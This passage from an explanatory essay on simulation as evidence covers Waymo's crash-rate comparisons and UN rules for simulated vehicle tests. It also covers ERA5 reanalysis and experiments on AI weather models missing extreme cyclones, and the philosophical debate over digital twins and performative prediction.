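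The reports attribute the problems at roadworks to recognition and priorities but don't explain why testing missed both. The power cut is the clearest case of a fault outside the individual car, because there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. Simulation could still have exposed the shortage if it had included those people.

Waymo could settle much of this by replaying its recordings of incidents in simulation, using the software the car was running at the time. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the simulator can represent the event, and the tests either didn't include it or accepted the outcome. If the simulated car behaves correctly, the simulation is missing something important.

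### Crash rates against human drivers

The strongest evidence that Waymo's method works is its record of crashes. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. These are the crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
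| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury crash rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The company also adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

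Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Even outside researchers need the company's mileage, so they can make this comparison only for operators that publish it, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

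The evidence is good enough to conclude that these cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers on ordinary city streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker because US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would cause only a few deaths over the distance these cars have driven.

The crash rates also leave out most of the incidents described above. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anybody doesn't raise the crash rate, and the comparison excludes freeways. Koopman adds that Waymo drove most of its miles with older software, so a good average is weak evidence that the latest release has no faults. The school bus problem was a fault of this kind, and it appeared after the fleet had already driven 100 million miles.

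The rates measure the whole operation, including the sensors, maps, remote helpers and choice of roads. Waymo has no comparable fleet that it developed without simulation, so readers also cannot tell from the rates how much simulation contributed.

### When regulators accept a simulated test

Waymo's American service doesn't need federal approval for its simulator. Companies in the US certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a defect. The European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries instead approve vehicles before sale, largely under rules agreed at a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations.

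These rules allow simulated tests as evidence if the company can show that the simulation deserves to be trusted. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the company to show that its simulation is valid for the scenario in question and to compare the results with physical tests. UN guidelines for automated driving set out a fuller credibility assessment, which the EU included in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. It examines five properties:

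| Property | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation represent, and what are the risks of relying on it? |
| Accuracy | How closely do the results match real measurements? |
| Correctness | Are the data, code and calculations sound? |
| Usability | Do the people who run it have the right training and procedures? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the roads, conditions and system under test? |

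Suppose a company runs the same 30 braking tests on a track and in simulation, and the car's final distance from the obstacle never differs by more than 0.5 metres between the two (invented figures). A simulated test in which the car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian is then fairly good evidence that the real car would stop in time. If the simulated car stops only 0.3 metres short, the real one might hit the pedestrian. The 30 tests also provide little evidence about braking on ice if the track was dry.

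The same limit applies to generated worlds. A company can compare a generated street with a recording of the same street, but it can't easily do so for a tornado or an elephant, where a generator is most useful. The UN guidelines therefore treat simulation as one source of evidence alongside track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in service.

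In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the forum, with a vote planned for June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so on that timetable this one would not apply before early 2027. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the US that don't use the approval system, but the American government would still have to turn it into national rules.

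## A digital copy of the atmosphere

AI weather models also learn from a simulated world, but one fitted to a vast number of real measurements. This record, called ERA5, reconstructs the weather at every hour since January 1940. It was produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs one of the world's leading physics-based forecasts. AI models trained on ERA5 now match or beat those forecasts on most standard measures and run thousands of times faster. Because many of these models learn from the same record, researchers can remove one kind of weather from it, train a model on the rest, and see how its forecasts get worse. ERA5 is also a good test of the philosophical claim that simulations influence what people treat as real.

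### How ERA5 fills in the past

Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites each measure part of the atmosphere, but much of it goes unmeasured at any given moment. A reanalysis fills the gaps by running a weather model over a past period and repeatedly correcting it with observations. ECMWF produced the ERA5 reanalysis with the forecasting system it was running in 2016, according to Hersbach (2020).

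The correction is called data assimilation. For a single quantity, let $x_b$ be the model's short forecast and $y$ a measurement, with typical errors $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$. The corrected value is

$$x_a=x_b+K\,(y-x_b),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}.$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that the model puts the pressure at the centre of a storm at 980 hectopascals (hPa) with a typical error of 6, and a buoy measures 970 with a typical error of 2. Then $K$ is 0.9 and the corrected pressure is 971. Engineers might raise the buoy's error to 6 because one spot can't represent a whole grid cell. $K$ then falls to 0.5 and the corrected pressure is 975. Without a buoy or other relevant measurement, the value stays at 980, and ERA5 contains the model's forecast. The real calculation adjusts all the quantities together so that the model's run over several hours fits the observations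 from that period.

ERA5 divides the globe into cells about 31 km across and the air into 137 levels, up to a height of 80 km, according to ECMWF. Developers of AI models then select from this data. Pangu-Weather, an early and influential model, was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and used 13 levels, with five quantities at each level and four at the surface, according to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*.

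A tropical cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and a 31 km cell in ERA5 averages them with weaker winds nearby. ERA5 therefore underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues point out in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). Its rainfall estimates also have known weaknesses, partly because they make little direct use of rainfall measurements.

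Unlike the builders of most of the other simulated worlds, ERA5's builders did not choose how often events such as hurricanes occur, but developers who train models on it choose which years to use. A storm that hits a given place once in 150 years on average has only about a 22% chance of appearing there in a 37-year training period.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues at the University of Chicago and partner institutions tested what happens when a type of storm is missing from a model's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team created gray swans by deleting strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction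 to predict the next six hours, and so on.

A lower central pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly separates the major cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the weaker ones, and the team counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They prepared five versions of the years 1979 to 2015:

| Version | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
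| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same amount of data from the same seasons, but no strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Moments with such a storm in the western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Moments with such a storm in the North Atlantic |

The team trained five networks on each version, using different random starting values, and tested them on all 20 Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. They ran each network on each cyclone from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version for each starting time.

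One example is Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Networks trained on the full data or with random removals predicted this strengthening about a day late, but nearly all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly. Its predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

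The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, these networks predicted its growth fairly well for about a day. As the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the predicted growth slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm that was already stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

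The networks still predicted the storms' paths about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds aren't rare. The two groups also did equally well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual scores.

Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data harmed the predictions much less. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The Atlantic result was similar. This surprised the team, because the input indirectly indicates where each storm is, so the network could have learned that strong cyclones don't happen in that ocean.

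The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hPa, but these didn't help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from moisture that rises and condenses, so the relationship between pressure and wind differs. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned to a similar storm in a new place, but not to a tropical cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

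Nor does a failure to obey physics explain the result. Away from the ground, the winds of a real cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the speed of the circling wind, $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure and the right side is the outward effect of the circling. Near the centre, the networks trained on everything broke this balance about as badly as the others, yet they predicted the storms' strength much better.

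### Why this is a clean test

Most comparisons in robotics change several things at once. In the Genie Sim experiment, the simulated data that beat real data were also three times as plentiful. The networks behind SynthFaces and its rivals differed in design as well as in training faces. In the cyclone experiment, the design stayed the same and the random version controlled for the amount of data. If $E$ is the average error on the Category 5 storms, then

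$$E_{\text{no strong}}-E_{\text{full}}=(E_{\text{no strong}}-E_{\text{random}})+(E_{\text{random}}-E_{\text{full}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the missing storms and the second is the effect of having less data. The second was close to zero, so almost all of the extra error came from the missing storms.

Weather records also provide the test cases. Sun's team had years of later storms, already recorded in the same format as the training data. A robotics team that deleted every drawer with a recessed grip from its library would have to find real drawers and run the trials.

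That convenience also limits the result, because the team trained and tested inside ERA5, where storms are too weak. The team counted 20 Category 5 cyclones in six years of ERA5, while the real average is 5 to 7 per year. The experiment therefore isolates a gap in the training data but doesn't measure the difference between ERA5 and the real atmosphere. It also covers only one type of storm and one model, which the team chose partly because it takes relatively little computing to train. Even so, the 25 networks took about 700 days of computing on a single high-end processor. Sun and colleagues predict that other AI weather models will have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way.

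### Records that fell after training

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The 12-hour maximum there in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

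This probably doesn't contradict the cyclone result. Dubai had not had such a storm during the training years, but storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. The team calls learning from these storms "translocation". Its further tests support this explanation and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms.

A dispute about heat records depends partly on the same distinction. Earlier in 2026, a team led by Zhongwei Zhang reported that AI models underestimated how often records are broken and by how much, and that ECMWF's best single forecast did better. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that the AI models in that study were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes.

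For example, suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best forecast of the average is 39. If the temperature breaks the record, that forecast will be 3 degrees too low, even though it was the correct average. An ensemble, a set of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes, would show a 25% chance of 42 degrees.

AI ensembles do well on this fairer test. Van Velthoven's team compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Two days ahead, their error scores were 18 to 34% lower than ECMWF's for heat records and 34 to 41% lower for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat was only 2 to 10%. Three of the four also did better on wind records two days ahead, but the smallest model did 29% worse.

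Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached a similar conclusion about heat, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it. Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16%, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse overall on extremes.

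These results refute the general claim that AI models can't forecast weather beyond local records, but not Sun's result, because a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data. The evidence is also weakest for the most extreme cases. Van Velthoven's study had only 28 cases of record heat at its highest threshold, counting each grid cell and time separately, and much of the AI models' advantage there came from raising fewer false alarms.

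Chalumeau and colleagues tested cyclone forecasts from FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more detailed operational data. In 2025, it forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 storms better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak, and closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational data. The team suggests that ERA5's influence persisted through the second stage of training.

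*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on atmospheric data and a separate database of cyclones. It predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models, although its input grid is even coarser than those of other global models. This suggests that AI models had needed accurate records of storm strength more than finer atmospheric data.

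### Storms that never happened

A separate database helps with storms that have occurred, but it can't supply one stronger than any on record. Giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest adding simulated storms. They are cautious about using generative AI for this because nobody had shown that it could make realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They prefer physics-based models, although a simulated cyclone also has to fit into the surrounding global weather.

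Ordinary simulation produces extremes too rarely, so researchers use rare-event sampling. Suppose a storm becomes extreme only by passing three stages, and one run in ten passes each (invented figures). About one run in 1,000 then produces the extreme storm. A team can instead start 100 runs, keep the ten that pass the first stage, make ten slightly altered copies of each, and repeat this at the next stage. For roughly the cost of 100 complete runs, it gets about ten extreme storms instead of a 10% chance of one. It also still knows their natural frequency:

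$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001.$$

This matters for training, because a model that sees far too many extreme storms might predict them too often.

An AI model can speed up the search for extreme weather by predicting early which simulation runs are likely to produce it. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines such a model with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model.

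In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took real storms and adjusted their starting conditions step by step, using a weather model that can calculate how each small change affects the outcome. In the simulation, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, became a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They did the same with four other hurricanes, and they list training data among the possible uses.

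A convincing test would be to add simulated Category 5 cyclones to the data from which Sun's team had removed the strong ones, retrain the network, and see whether it predicts the 20 storms in ERA5. If it did, the simulated storms would have made up for the real ones that were removed. If it predicted storms of the right strength in the wrong circumstances, the simulated storms were probably not realistic enough.

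### Destination Earth and the steering argument

ERA5 reconstructs the past. The European Union's Destination Earth project has a more ambitious aim, to build a digital twin of the whole planet. In 2020, the European Commission said the twin would "test scenarios that would enable more sustainable development" and support environmental policy. Korenhof and colleagues, whose five traits of a digital twin appeared in the first section, use the project as their main example of why twins need philosophical scrutiny. Their argument has four steps:

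1. A representation requires selection. Somebody chooses the sensors, units, level of detail and boundaries. A twin of a pig can easily include its feed and growth, but its comfort is much harder to record.
2. Selection embeds a norm. A twin that is meant to optimise a maize crop needs an idea of a good crop, such as a larger, tastier or yellower one. Designers build that idea into the choice of data and settings, where users may not notice it.
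3. The copy stands in for the thing. A dairy farmer who manages milk production through a twin might visit the cows only to check that the twin is right.
4. Decisions based on the copy push the thing towards it. People choose among the options that the twin shows and lose sight of the others. The next measurements come from a farm that those decisions have already changed, so farm and twin grow more alike.

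Korenhof and colleagues conclude that a digital twin is a technique for steering something towards a goal, and the representation is only one part of that technique. They compare it to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, whose name comes from the Greek word for steering. They argue that describing a twin as a faithful copy hides who is steering and towards what goal. For example, a farmer might come to depend on the software company whose idea of a good harvest is built into the twin.

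They don't reject digital twins, which could, for example, help a grower produce as many tomatoes as possible without pesticides. But they suspect that numerical goals, such as yield, will be easier to pursue than a pig's happiness.

### The argument applied to the weather

ERA5 clearly involves selection, but the second step fits it less well because ERA5 contains no ideal atmosphere against which to judge the real one. Its makers decided what was important enough to represent, whereas the maize twin also ranks outcomes as better or worse. Korenhof and colleagues derive their norm from the fact that twins diagnose and optimise, and ERA5 does neither.

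ERA5 stands in for the real atmosphere, supplying both the training data and, in many tests, the ground truth. Van Velthoven's team measured how much this matters by scoring the same temperature forecasts first against ERA5 and then against another ECMWF product, the starting conditions of its high-resolution forecast. All four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one when scored against ERA5. In two-day forecasts scored against the other product, three of them had errors 43 to 61% higher than the physics-based ensemble. Only WeatherNext 2, which had trained on that product, still did better, with errors 31% lower.

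The two products even differ in how many records were broken in 2022. With the same thresholds, ERA5 has 5,129 cases of record heat and the other product has 3,514. For record wind, ERA5 has 2,971 cases and the other has 5,838. Both are reconstructions, so neither can be used to determine which is closer to the real atmosphere.

The fourth step fails because a forecast doesn't affect the storm. Hurricane Lee would have strengthened even if every model had wrongly predicted that it would stay weak. A forecast can lead people to evacuate, which changes the damage but not the storm itself. Under the strict vocabulary, ERA5 is a digital shadow because data flow from the atmosphere to the copy but not back.

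Destination Earth is different because it is meant to inform policy. If governments use it to decide where to plant forests or allow building, their decisions will change the land and, slowly, the climate it represents. The steering argument therefore applies to only some uses of an Earth model.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Digital Twins*, give the fourth step a mathematical form. They use the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that affect their own outcomes. Let $\theta$ be a model's settings, and let $D(\theta)$ be the data that the world produces once people use the model. For the weather, $D$ is the same whatever the model predicts. For traffic it isn't, because drivers follow the directions. A model is performatively stable if its settings are the best ones for the data that it has helped to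 produce:

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,D(\theta_{PS})\big),$$

where the risk is the model's average error. Retraining such a model on new data gives no reason to change it.

Take a city whose twin predicts how many people will cycle along a road, and which builds a cycle lane if the prediction is above 1,000 a day. Suppose that 200 people would cycle there without a lane and 2,000 with one (invented figures):

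| Prediction | What the city does | Actual cyclists | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Builds nothing | 200 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Builds the lane | 2,000 | 0 |

Both predictions are perfectly accurate and stable. If a twin starts with the low prediction, each year's data will confirm it. Burr and colleagues call this performative lock-in and think it is most likely where a twin also controls what it measures. They mention Singapore's road pricing, which adjusts tolls to influence traffic, as a partial precedent.

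Their example of a flood twin is closer to Destination Earth. A city that models floods but not heat will plan its building permits, insurance and investment around floods. Those decisions then make the choice to model floods rather than heat look correct, and they become harder to reverse as they accumulate.

Feedback can also push the world away from the copy. If a navigation app shows an empty side street, drivers fill it and the prediction becomes false. Burr and colleagues describe a similar case with electric cars. When many chargers switch on at the hour with the cheapest electricity, they create a new peak in demand. The fourth step of the steering argument needs feedback that confirms the prediction, as with the cycle lane, and only evidence about a given twin can show whether it has that kind of feedback.

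Burr's team has no field evidence of lock-in and lists long-term studies as future work. In the team's toy traffic model, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how aggressively an app reroutes drivers, and an invented penalty for long and unpredictable journeys is lowest at about 0.3. The paper calls this a stable point where the system gets stuck, but the curve doesn't demonstrate lock-in. It compares penalties after drivers have adjusted to each setting, so it identifies the best setting by that measure, which isn't necessarily a stable one.

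### What observations can correct

Engineers can reply that they constantly compare their copies with the world, and for weather this is a very good answer. Meteorologists check forecasts against the actual weather every day, station measurements supported the AI models' results on heat, and the cyclone database helped correct ERA5's errors in cyclone intensity. If ERA5 had replaced the atmosphere, as a philosopher might say, it would be hard to explain how meteorologists know that its cyclones are too weak.

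The reply works only where somebody measures the right thing. In the assimilation formula, a quantity without observations keeps the model's value. ERA5 includes estimates of its own uncertainty, which can alert users to poorly observed places and times, but not to something it doesn't represent at all. Korenhof and colleagues give the example of a forest twin that leaves out unknown soil organisms. Managers could improve the forest for every species in the twin while driving an unrecorded one to extinction, and the twin's figures would show success.

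Korenhof, Giesbers and Sanderse (2023) have since examined how people see and record the data for twins. Rainfall shows why both seeing and recording matter. Gauges and satellites detect rain, but ERA5's rainfall comes largely from the model. Developers can avoid this problem by training on a rainfall dataset derived from observations, as Sun's team suggests, but no such dataset can exist for an organism that nobody has looked for.

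In the cycle lane example, the city counts its cyclists correctly and the twin predicts that number correctly, so more counting won't show that a lane would bring 1,800 more. To find that out, the city would have to act against the prediction somewhere, for example by building lanes on a few randomly chosen roads. Weather forecasters don't need such trials, because the atmosphere regularly produces conditions that their models didn't predict.

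Residents could also ask for things to be added to a digital twin. Korenhof and colleagues suggest letting a wide group of people use a twin to explore different futures, and Dawkins and Kitchin (2025) have taken up the idea of participatory steering. This could help with the flood twin, because people who live in hot flats know that heat is missing from it. They would need some say over what the twin represents, because heat would still be missing if a public meeting could only choose between flood defences.
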